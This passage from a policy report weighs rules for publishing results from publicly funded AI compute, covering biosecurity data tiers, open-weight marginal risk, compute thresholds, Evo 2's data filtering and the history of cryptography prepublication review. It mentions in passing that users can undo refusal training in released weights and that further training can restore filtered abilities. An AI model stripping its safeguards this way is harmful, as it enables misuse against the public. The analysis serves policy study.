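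Free computing time alone might not bring a project under the policy, because the policy defines an award as a "provision of funds" and an allocation provides machine time. Most academic teams also have federal grants, so the question matters mainly for companies and privately funded researchers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research unless it involves certain listed pathogens and toxins.

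The exception for countries of concern is stricter. A federally funded project with a partner laboratory in China would be ineligible even if both sides only ran software. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university would not trigger the ban, because the ban covers only research done in a country of concern, or outside the United States by people or institutions of concern.

The White House science office is to set up a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the funding ban for laboratory work. Monitoring could lead to rules later, but the policy gives the group no power to stop or review a project.

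NIH is also rewriting its laboratory safety rules. The draft, as summarised in NIH (2026), would cover biomedical research "in laboratory settings" with pathogens, toxins and genetically modified organisms, so it would not apply to a team that only trains models. In written testimony, Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, had urged a House committee to make sure that the revision dealt with AI in biological design (Pannu, 2025).

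The government requires a check when someone orders the DNA needed to make a design. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring everyone who receives federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check the customer and the sequence. NIH has set a deadline of July 2027. The Congressional Research Service notes that the duties fall on suppliers and customers but not necessarily on the developers of AI design tools. A developer could therefore publish a dangerous model without breaking this rule, though the model's users would have more trouble ordering the DNA from an American supplier.

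### Restricting the data

Other proposals would control some of the data used to train biological AI models. More than 100 researchers endorsed a call for safeguards after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues took up the call in a 2026 *Science* paper, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*.

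*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new pathogen data into five tiers. The lowest tier holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest holds data that could teach a model how viruses with pandemic potential become more dangerous than their natural forms. Users would have to identify themselves to access the middle and second-highest tiers. As the risk rises, they would also need approval for each use, and the highest tier would require screening beforehand.

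For the two highest tiers, researchers would work inside a *trusted research environment*, a locked-down computer system that holds the data. They would bring in their code and could take out only results that had passed a check. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records. If researchers trained a model there on the most hazardous material, the system should prevent them from exporting the model's weights.

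Bloomfield and colleagues propose that biologists classify their data before collecting any, and that a local or regional committee review the decision by a fixed deadline. They want clear technical rules in place of tests such as what a scientist could have "reasonably anticipated". They also want a right of appeal for scientists and an independent Pathogen Data Board, because they think an agency that funds research is a poor judge of its risks. Unlike the grant policies, their rules would also apply to privately funded scientists.

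These proposals would affect computational researchers when they request data, earlier than any publication rule could. They would also limit what a publication condition could reasonably require. A team on Isambard-AI that trained a model on top-tier data could not keep Bristol's promise to make all its results freely available, because it could not take the weights out of the secure system. NAIRR's phrase "to the extent possible" would cover that case. Biologists who produced the data could face the same conflict if their funder expected them to deposit it openly.

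Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if the most dangerous data stayed under control, developers could release other models with less worry that somebody would retrain them for harm. This gives the proposal an advantage over reviewing papers, since a few restrictions on data might replace many disputes over what can be published.

The advantage depends on the assumption, which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain, that a model needs detailed measurements of how viruses behave before it can do the most worrying things. Some models already predict aspects of viral fitness from genetic sequences alone, and if that approach keeps improving, the tiers would protect the wrong data. The rules would also apply only to new data, so data already online would stay there, and a country that declined to join could publish what the others had restricted.

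Restrictions on publication are also hard to apply during an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data on the virus and a committee that takes weeks to decide would be too slow. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but some of the data released would remain public after the outbreak ended.

American lawmakers have so far shown more interest in pooling biological data than in restricting them. Pannu asked Congress to have the White House science office draw up a targeted framework for data controls. The *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026*, a bipartisan bill, would instead have the Energy Department combine scattered biological datasets for use in AI at one of its national laboratories. The bill requires access controls that match the sensitivity of the data, according to Clarksville Now. The department already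 runs some of the largest public computers for science, so if the bill passes, it could decide who may use the data, allocate the machines to train models on them, and set the terms for publishing the results.

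## What published AI results can enable

American biosecurity policy does not restrict most computational research, and whether that is wise depends on what readers can do with published AI results. A state laboratory or a professional hacking group already employs skilled people, so a publication mainly saves it time. A person with a grievance and little training gains far more from anything that replaces skill. Software firms, hospitals and vaccine makers read the same publications, but benefit only if they can act on what they learn.

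### Five outputs and their readers

Suppose again that a university group has trained a model that is good at finding faults in the software that runs water plants.

If the group publishes a paper, a skilled attacker learns that the approach succeeds and can skip the attempts that failed. This is useful to know even without the details, as it was after Fouchier's conference talk on influenza. An untrained attacker gets much less from a paper, because turning a described method into a working tool is difficult, although AI models that write code are making it easier. If a journal retracts the paper, that only warns readers that a finding is unreliable. Plant operators also benefit from the paper, and they usually need less detail than an attacker does. They must know which products have the fault and how to protect them, so the group can often leave out the working attack without making the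 paper much less useful to them.

Code helps an untrained reader more than an expert because the group has already turned an idea into a tool, which an expert could have done in a few weeks. The group can delete the code from its own website but not from other people's computers. The usual argument for publishing attack tools is that operators can run them against their own equipment. This works for operators who have staff to run the tool and a supplier that will fix the flaws they find, but a small rural water company may have neither.

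An untrained person can do little with a dataset directly, but a skilled one can train another model on it. A dataset may become more dangerous after release, because later training methods can extract more from it. It can also be dangerous even if no single record looks alarming. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) argue in *The time window before biological AI spreads* that large collections of genetic sequences, even from unregulated organisms, may contribute to advanced abilities once a developer pools them. Defenders can use the same data to build diagnostic tests and detectors.

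AI developers seldom publish their training data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium that trained a model on public supercomputers released its data, along with the weights and training code. A publicly funded dataset may therefore have few substitutes, which would make it more useful both to honest researchers and to people who might misuse it.

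Model weights are the most consequential output for both skilled and unskilled readers. Britain's AI Security Institute notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, control who has access, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, and users can often reverse the training that made the model refuse harmful requests. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, adds that well-meaning users can weaken safeguards by accident when they train a model on new data, and that standard tests often miss the change.

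The cost of running a large model offers little protection against untrained attackers. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models it used for comparison. Safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of the open models.

Defenders also gain a lot from published weights. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so patient data stay on site. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, is impossible without the weights.

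An evaluation score is usually the safest result to publish, although an attacker might use it to choose a model. Publishing the model's answers as well is dangerous if they include working attacks, for example on water plants. Publishing the test questions can stop the test from measuring ability, because other developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the questions cannot be made secret again.

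AISI's own report is a reasonable example of how to publish useful scores. It gives average success rates on 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from data analyst to expert level, and average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A security manager could use those figures to argue for a larger budget, but an attacker would learn very little from them about how to break in.

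### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Suppose attackers would break into ten water companies a year using existing tools, and eleven if the group released its model. The marginal risk is one break-in a year. If suppliers also used the model to repair faults, preventing three break-ins a year, the release would reduce the total harm.

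A general-purpose model is best compared with the best open model that anyone can already download. Such models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In September, Mozilla reported an average gap of about four months.

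Most measurements of hacking ability show a similar or slightly longer delay:

| Test | Open model | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The CAISI figure comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the same model's overall ability about six months behind. The Epoch figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief* in October. AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so the gap has narrowed.

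These delays measure how long ago closed models reached a given score, which is a poor guide to how much better those models are now. When closed models improve suddenly, an open model can be a few months behind and still be far weaker. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint British and American test found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, beat GLM-5.2 at offensive tasks but was well behind the leading American models. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

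A publicly funded language model that is weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro offers little to attackers or rival states. Releasing it could still help schools, companies and researchers who want a model that has published training data or works better in a less widely spoken language, so the benefits may be large while the added risk is close to zero.

The argument that a new model adds little to what is already available has a flaw when many developers use it one after another. Each release becomes part of what is available, so the next developer can truthfully say that a slightly better model adds little. Many small additions can produce a large change that nobody decided to make. The Centre for Future Generations describes a version of this problem from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as carrying a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear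 weapons, while DeepSeek had openly released an update to its R1 model that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, as the think tank acknowledges, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores implied. But other developers can still use such a release to justify their own.

Marginal risk is also hard to measure, especially in biology. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the US government that it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design tools, such as the first Evo model, might help someone develop a weapon. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency then studying open models, quotes the comment in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Without such evaluations, any claim that the marginal risk was low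 or high was an assumption.

A specialised model may have no close substitute, so publishing it is more likely to add a new risk than publishing another chatbot. Hundreds of companies and laboratories compete to build chatbots, but very few train large models on DNA or on the control software of water plants. Public compute exists largely to support that kind of neglected work. The projects most likely to add a new risk are therefore those building the leading scientific models in their fields, even if those models are much smaller than commercial chatbots.

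### Are public machines large enough to matter?

The largest allocation in the *AI open access call*, 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, would supply about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at the chips' peak speed. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Assuming a run averages 35 per cent of the peak, though this varies between projects, the allocation would supply about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

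Evo 2 is a useful comparison. The Arc Institute, a research non-profit in California, announced this DNA model in February 2025. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* reports that the project used some 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips and far more computing than any earlier AI model for biology. According to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*, Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and its training data included over 9.3 trillion DNA letters. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per weight per unit of data. Six times 40 billion times 9.3 trillion is about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The rule is only approximate for Evo 2, which is designed differently from an ordinary language model.

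| Quantity of computing | Operations |
|---|---|
| Revoked US threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ |
| Largest 2026 allocation on Isambard-AI | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, estimated | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ |
| All 8 million GPU hours in the 2026 call | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The whole of Isambard-AI for a year | 6 × 10²⁵ |

Training Evo 2 on Isambard-AI would have taken roughly 1.8 million GPU hours under these assumptions, about a quarter more than the largest allocation. The call's total budget was enough to train four such models. A single British project could therefore train a model with close to the compute used for the most compute-intensive biological model of early 2025, but not a rival to the leading chatbots, which need far more.

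The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). Systemic risks are risks, specific to the most advanced models, that could significantly affect the European market. The largest Isambard-AI project would reach less than a fifth of that threshold, and the whole machine would take about two months to reach it. The presumption would therefore matter only to a government that gave one team most of a national supercomputer. Isambard-AI is in Britain, outside the EU, but the arithmetic is similar for public machines in member states.

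President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A project on Isambard-AI would pass the biological limit with about 80,000 GPU hours, near the bottom of the call's range of 50,000 to 1.4 million. Almost any large biological training run in that call would therefore have exceeded the American threshold, but none would come near the European one.

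Thresholds like these are popular because officials can check them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that chips are physical objects that are easy to count and can be withheld from a user, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. A government that runs its own supercomputer has this advantage in full, because it can see how much time each project uses and can cut the project off. It loses the advantage when a team posts its model's weights, since others can then copy them.

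But the number of computing operations is a poor measure of danger. Sastry and colleagues themselves list narrow models that have dangerous abilities but need little computing among the weaknesses of governing AI through chips. They add that better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing. In an example of a different kind of harm, NTIA noted that people were producing sexual images of children with models far smaller than those the US government classed as potentially dangerous. A limit low enough to catch small harmful models would also catch a huge number of harmless ones.

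A team can also save most of the computing by starting from a model that somebody else has trained. If the water-plant group downloaded GLM-5.3 and used its allocation only to teach the model about control systems, the operations on Isambard-AI would be a small part of the total, but the model would still begin with all the hacking ability that Z.ai had given it. Under Europe's rule, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a developer above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about what the model can do.

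### Evo 2 and the viruses its developers left out

Evo 2 shows why counting operations can miss the main risk. Its developers trained it on genomes from all domains of life to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. A model that does this well learns patterns that natural selection has left in genomes, so researchers can use it to estimate whether a mutation is likely to matter. The Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* stressed the model's broad release to scientists around the world. A doctor studying an inherited disease could use it without owning a supercomputer.

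The developers removed viruses that infect humans and similar organisms from the training data for safety reasons, and the finished model did poorly in tests on proteins from human viruses, according to *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Trump and colleagues conclude that the make-up of a dataset affects what a model can do. A version trained on the full collection would have used practically the same number of operations and appeared in the same row of the table above, but it would have contained more information about human viruses.

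This safeguard makes Evo 2 less useful to scientists who design vaccines and track outbreaks, who are among those who would benefit most from a model of human viruses. The developers accepted that limitation so that they could publish everything else, a trade-off that is attractive to any team required to publish its work.

Later tests by other researchers have found that filtering a model's training data is a less dependable safeguard than it first appeared. Developers cannot control further training once other people have the weights, and in some cases such training has restored part of the missing ability. Filtering still hinders people who lack the skill to retrain a model, but a team should not assume it removes all the risk of publishing the weights.

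The tests measured a model's predictions on a computer. Gavi notes that someone turning a design into a virus would still have to obtain the physical genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it in a suitable laboratory. For now, these steps protect the public much better than the filtering does. They protect least against well-equipped laboratories, which are also the most able to retrain the model.

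On publicly funded computers, filtering training data conflicts with full publication. Filtering is most effective while the developer keeps the weights and can decide who trains the model further. Terms such as Bristol's push a biology team towards releasing the weights, and if the team also published the filtered-out data, the filtering would achieve nothing.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

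Publication can still be the right choice for a risky result if it helps defenders more than attackers. The usual precedent is computer security, where publishing software faults has often made software safer by pressing suppliers to repair them and alerting users to install the repairs. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that the same would hold for their field. The balance depends on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can widely deploy a remedy. A company can repair a program in days, but a weakness in human behaviour or the body may have no comparable repair.

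Four years later, NTIA weighed three policies for open weights: restricting them, monitoring them and preparing to act, or leaving them alone and perhaps encouraging them. Restriction would hinder malicious users and rival states, but it would also hinder safety research and push talent abroad, and it would achieve little if other countries kept publishing. NTIA chose monitoring, which would let the government collect evidence before intervening.

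The US government now collects that evidence, but largely after release. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI issued its assessment on 8 July. If the testers had found a severe danger, the weights would already have been public for three weeks. Monitoring can therefore warn defenders about a released model and inform decisions about the next one, but it cannot recall published weights. Mozilla reports that the government still decided against a ban on open weights after debating one in the summer of 2026.

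In April 2026, Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to about 50 partners, who found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, according to Trump and colleagues. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The partners' results are strong evidence that a powerful model can help defenders if they get it first. They are weaker evidence about open publication, because the partners had large security teams and attackers did not have the model at the same time. Trump and colleagues also observe that people may find flaws at this scale faster than institutions can confirm and repair them.

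Other evidence suggests that attackers have the advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that an open model could use newly published fixes for the Firefox browser to work out attacks before the fixes had reached users. A fix protects only the people who have installed it, and it can also draw attention to the flaw. Large companies can respond by updating faster, but water plants, hospitals and other users of old equipment often cannot.

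Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has made the best-known recent case that fears of open models are exaggerated. In the autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers comparable, had been freely available for over a month without obvious disaster. That comparison fits Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month delay. But Lambert (2026) reconsidered the claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a run of critical flaws came to light in widely used software in October.

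Lambert largely stands by it, though nervously, and now thinks "fine" understated the cost and disruption of making software safer. Finding a fault is only one step in an attack. A criminal who can exploit Firefox, for example, must still get people to visit a malicious website. Lambert also thinks open models help to balance attack and defence. These are good reasons to doubt predictions of sudden collapse, but weaker grounds for confidence that a release does no harm, because a month or two is a short test and successful intruders seldom announce themselves. The October disclosures also cannot be attributed to open models alone, since defenders and attackers were using closed ones too.

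Software defenders have so far had some warning because the most capable models have been closed, and open ones have followed months later. AISI treats this gap as time to prepare. A specialised model from a public supercomputer may have no closed predecessor, in which case defenders have only the time the team allows before publishing.

Biologists need more time to prepare defences than software firms do. Trump and colleagues estimate that assessing a biological model's risks may take weeks or months, and they consider the 30 days of early government access in the American executive order of June 2026 a poor measure of readiness. Suppliers of synthetic DNA may have to update their checks, and public health laboratories may have to test whether their diagnostics still work. Delaying the release of a model's weights helps only if these defenders know about the model and prepare during the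 delay.

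## Review before publication in cryptography

*Prepublication review* is the examination of a manuscript before publication by a government or other body with power to advise or require changes. A government can use it to gain time for defenders. Its force depends on the penalty for refusing. A voluntary scheme has none. If review is a condition of funding, an author who refuses breaks an agreement and may lose the grant. Under a legal prohibition, the author commits an offence by publishing, regardless of who funded the work.

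American cryptographers, who study the mathematics of keeping messages secret, faced all of these between 1977 and 1981. Their position was much like that of today's users of public compute. Most were academics with public grants, they produced ideas and programs rather than viruses, and the same result could help a bank protect its records or help a spy read them. Their opponent was the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign governments' communications and protects secret American ones.

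### Why the NSA objected

Until the 1970s, few people outside the NSA did research in cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle proposed public-key cryptography, in which everyone may know how to encrypt a message but only the recipient can read it. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, then at MIT, turned the idea into a working system, now called RSA. RSA relies on the fact that a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers but cannot feasibly recover them from the product.

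According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a history written for the Corson study, the NSA feared that published research would lead foreign governments to adopt codes it could not break, notice weaknesses in their existing codes, or learn how to attack American ones. Codes also stay in service for decades, and in 1982 the agency was working on equipment meant to last until 2030. But Wallerstein saw a danger in secrecy too, because businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage.

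The first clash came before a 1977 symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, when a member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn the institute that some of the papers might break arms export law. Meyer worked for the NSA, which said he had acted on his own. According to Susan Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Rivest stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers, then resumed. The symposium went ahead, though professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them. The government took no action, but Meyer's private letter had been enough to interrupt the mailing of the RSA paper.

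### The secrecy order on Davida's invention

In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university. Six months later the Patent Office issued a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Davida risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

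The act is still in force. It applies to inventions in patent applications, so Davida would probably have avoided the order if he had published a paper and never applied for a patent. The act could therefore affect users of public compute whose terms steer them towards patents. Idaho National Laboratory, for example, requires users to protect an invention until someone can file for a patent. A secrecy order on that application would override the user's promise to publish.

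### Adleman's grant

The NSA could also influence research through NSF, which funded much of it. In 1977 an NSF official agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, on the understanding that NSF would disregard any objection made without reasons. In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote to NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The agency thought that openly publishing their probable results would seriously harm national security.

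NSF told Adleman that it could not fund the cryptographic part of his work. Inman then called to offer NSA funding instead. Adleman had reason to hesitate, because NSA might classify research it funded. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would keep funding cryptography, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996).

NSF approved Adleman's grant in December 1980 with a new condition. Adleman had to tell NSF at once about any result that might need classifying, and hold back publication for up to 60 days while NSF reviewed the material. NSF could not classify anything itself, so it would pass the material to an agency that could. MIT refused the same wording for Rivest's grant, arguing that the clause was unnecessary because MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment.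 NSF and MIT agreed on different language, and Rivest got the grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters.

The clause limited the government as well as the researcher, because it allowed a delay of only two months unless the work was classified. But it left the grantee to judge first whether a finding might need classifying, and the grantee might know little about what foreign codebreakers could already do. Under an executive order of April 1982, anyone with a federal grant who believed that a finding needed classifying had to protect it. The University of Bristol's terms for Isambard-AI also leave the user to decide whether a result falls under security law, but no public body has to answer within a fixed time.

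### The voluntary scheme of 1981

In 1980 the American Council on Education, a university association, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Its nine members were academics and university administrators, apart from the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because none of them had sought a security clearance and they could not judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

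Under the scheme they approved in January 1981, authors would send manuscripts to the NSA at the same time as to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to take part or accept the outcome.

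Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. He also thought the public gained far more from open research than the NSA lost, and told the agency to do its job by staying ahead of others. An NSF advisory panel agreed that the scheme was unnecessary and would make American researchers less able and less willing to stay at the forefront.

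The NSA rarely asked for changes to the papers it reviewed. Wallerstein counted about 46 papers by 1982, two of which the agency thought had security implications. Landau, writing about a year later, counted 35, with minor changes to two. The totals differ, but both accounts include two problem papers, and the researchers who wrote them reached agreement with the agency. The scheme was still running in 1996, when the National Research Council found that the NSA had requested only a few changes and saw no lasting chilling effect on academic work.

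These figures are good evidence that review need not stifle a field, but weaker evidence that it protects anyone. An author who expected an objection could choose not to submit. The NSA itself worried that a journal might accept a "blockbuster" paper before the agency had finished reading it. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the published papers harmed American intelligence.

Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would work elsewhere. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, who mostly knew one another and published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the reviewing agency used cryptography every day. AI researchers publish far more papers than any agency could read before publication.

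Cryptographers also had reason to distrust the reviewer, because the NSA gains when other people's codes are weak. When the government adopted a standard code in 1977, some of the NSA's suggestions strengthened it against an attack that few people outside the agency and IBM knew about and that academics did not publish until around 1990. In that case, withholding a method while repairing the product worked. But the key, the secret number that unlocks a message, also shrank from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56, which made guessing it far easier. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) reports that, much later, leaked documents exposed the NSA's secret influence on a standard for generating keys, and that the government then withdrew the standard.

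### What the Constitution allows

American officials relied on requests and grant conditions partly because the First Amendment makes it difficult to prohibit publication. A *prior restraint* is an order that forbids speech before it takes place. In a 1971 ruling that still stands, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and held that courts must strongly presume that any prior restraint is unconstitutional.

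The presumption is not absolute. In 1979 a trial judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, even though the article was based on public sources. The judge lifted the order after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The Supreme Court has also enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writings for review, but he had received the government's secrets as an employee, unlike a university team that makes its own discovery.

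The government's other legal means of restricting publication was export control. Davida's dissent drew on a Justice Department memorandum that had concluded that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995, after the State Department told him that he would need an arms export licence to post his encryption program online. A federal trial court held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed, mainly because officials could refuse a licence at their discretion, without a firm deadline or proper review by a court.

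That appeal ruling no longer has any force. The full appeal court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. The trial court's opinions do not bind other judges. The firmest surviving precedent is *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a different appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It binds federal courts in four states.

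These cases give only partial protection to someone who wants to publish a trained model. The judges reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads billions of model weights this way, so a court could treat them more like a machine than a piece of writing.

In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against a confidentiality clause in an NIH research contract. NIH planned two contracts of about $1.5 million each for research on an artificial heart, and the clause would have required researchers to get government approval before publishing or publicly discussing preliminary results. Stanford refused the clause, lost the contract and sued. The government cited a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year that let it limit what staff in federally funded clinics said about abortion.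 The judge found that that decision did not justify controlling what university scientists said about their research, and held that the clause was too vague.

Universities still cite the decision, but it came from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that a funder may define the programme it pays for but may not use the money to control a recipient's speech outside it. A clause that covers only the funded results might pass that test, so the law remains unsettled. An American agency that wanted to add a security clause to free computing time would be safest requiring researchers to notify it and wait a short time before publishing, as in Adleman's grant. An open-ended veto would invite a lawsuit and could make the project lose its research exemption from export controls.

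None of these rulings helps users of Isambard-AI, because British researchers rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention protects expression but expressly lets governments restrict it to protect national security.

### The findings of late 2026

The dispute returned in the second half of 2026 over results that AI systems had produced inside companies. In July, researchers at Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described both attacks openly, since neither affected systems in use. On 30 November the company published work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newest cryptographic methods.

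In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer codes designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to such codes immediately.

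Defenders could therefore learn what to do without learning how the attack works. The influenza reviewers did not manage this, but it was possible here because the remedy was the same for everyone and needed no secret details. However, outsiders could not check the findings, and rivals learned from the disclosure that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them.

Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, wrote that the NSA had reportedly asked both companies some weeks earlier to stop their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. A Reuters story published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's research had stopped in November. The joint statement did not mention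 a pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that it was unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes. The Study Group's scheme also let the NSA see papers early, but it was voluntary. Reuters could not establish whether the new proposals would be formal requirements. If they were, and the NSA could block a paper, the companies would have a strong claim that this was a prior restraint. They may be reluctant to bring that claim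 against a government that forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June.

The best-known case against slowing the work is *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), by Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten codes in use, because engineers need time to respond, but she opposes slowing discovery itself. She argues that people trust a code because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in public confidence in cryptography, though her argument is common among academics in the field.

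The findings support her, since two companies reached them separately within months and a third laboratory could presumably do the same. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Castro recalls that in the 1990s the government promoted an encryption chip that let officials recover the keys, and an outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it.

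Her argument is weaker on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work, and a thief cannot take a method that nobody has found. Replacing vulnerable encryption is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and smaller organisations will probably take longer. An adversary who has already recorded encrypted messages can read them once an attack becomes available, even if the sender has since changed to a stronger code. These are reasons to guard a discovery closely and delay its release, but they justify a pause in research only if rivals are unlikely to make the same discovery soon.

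### A company and a university team

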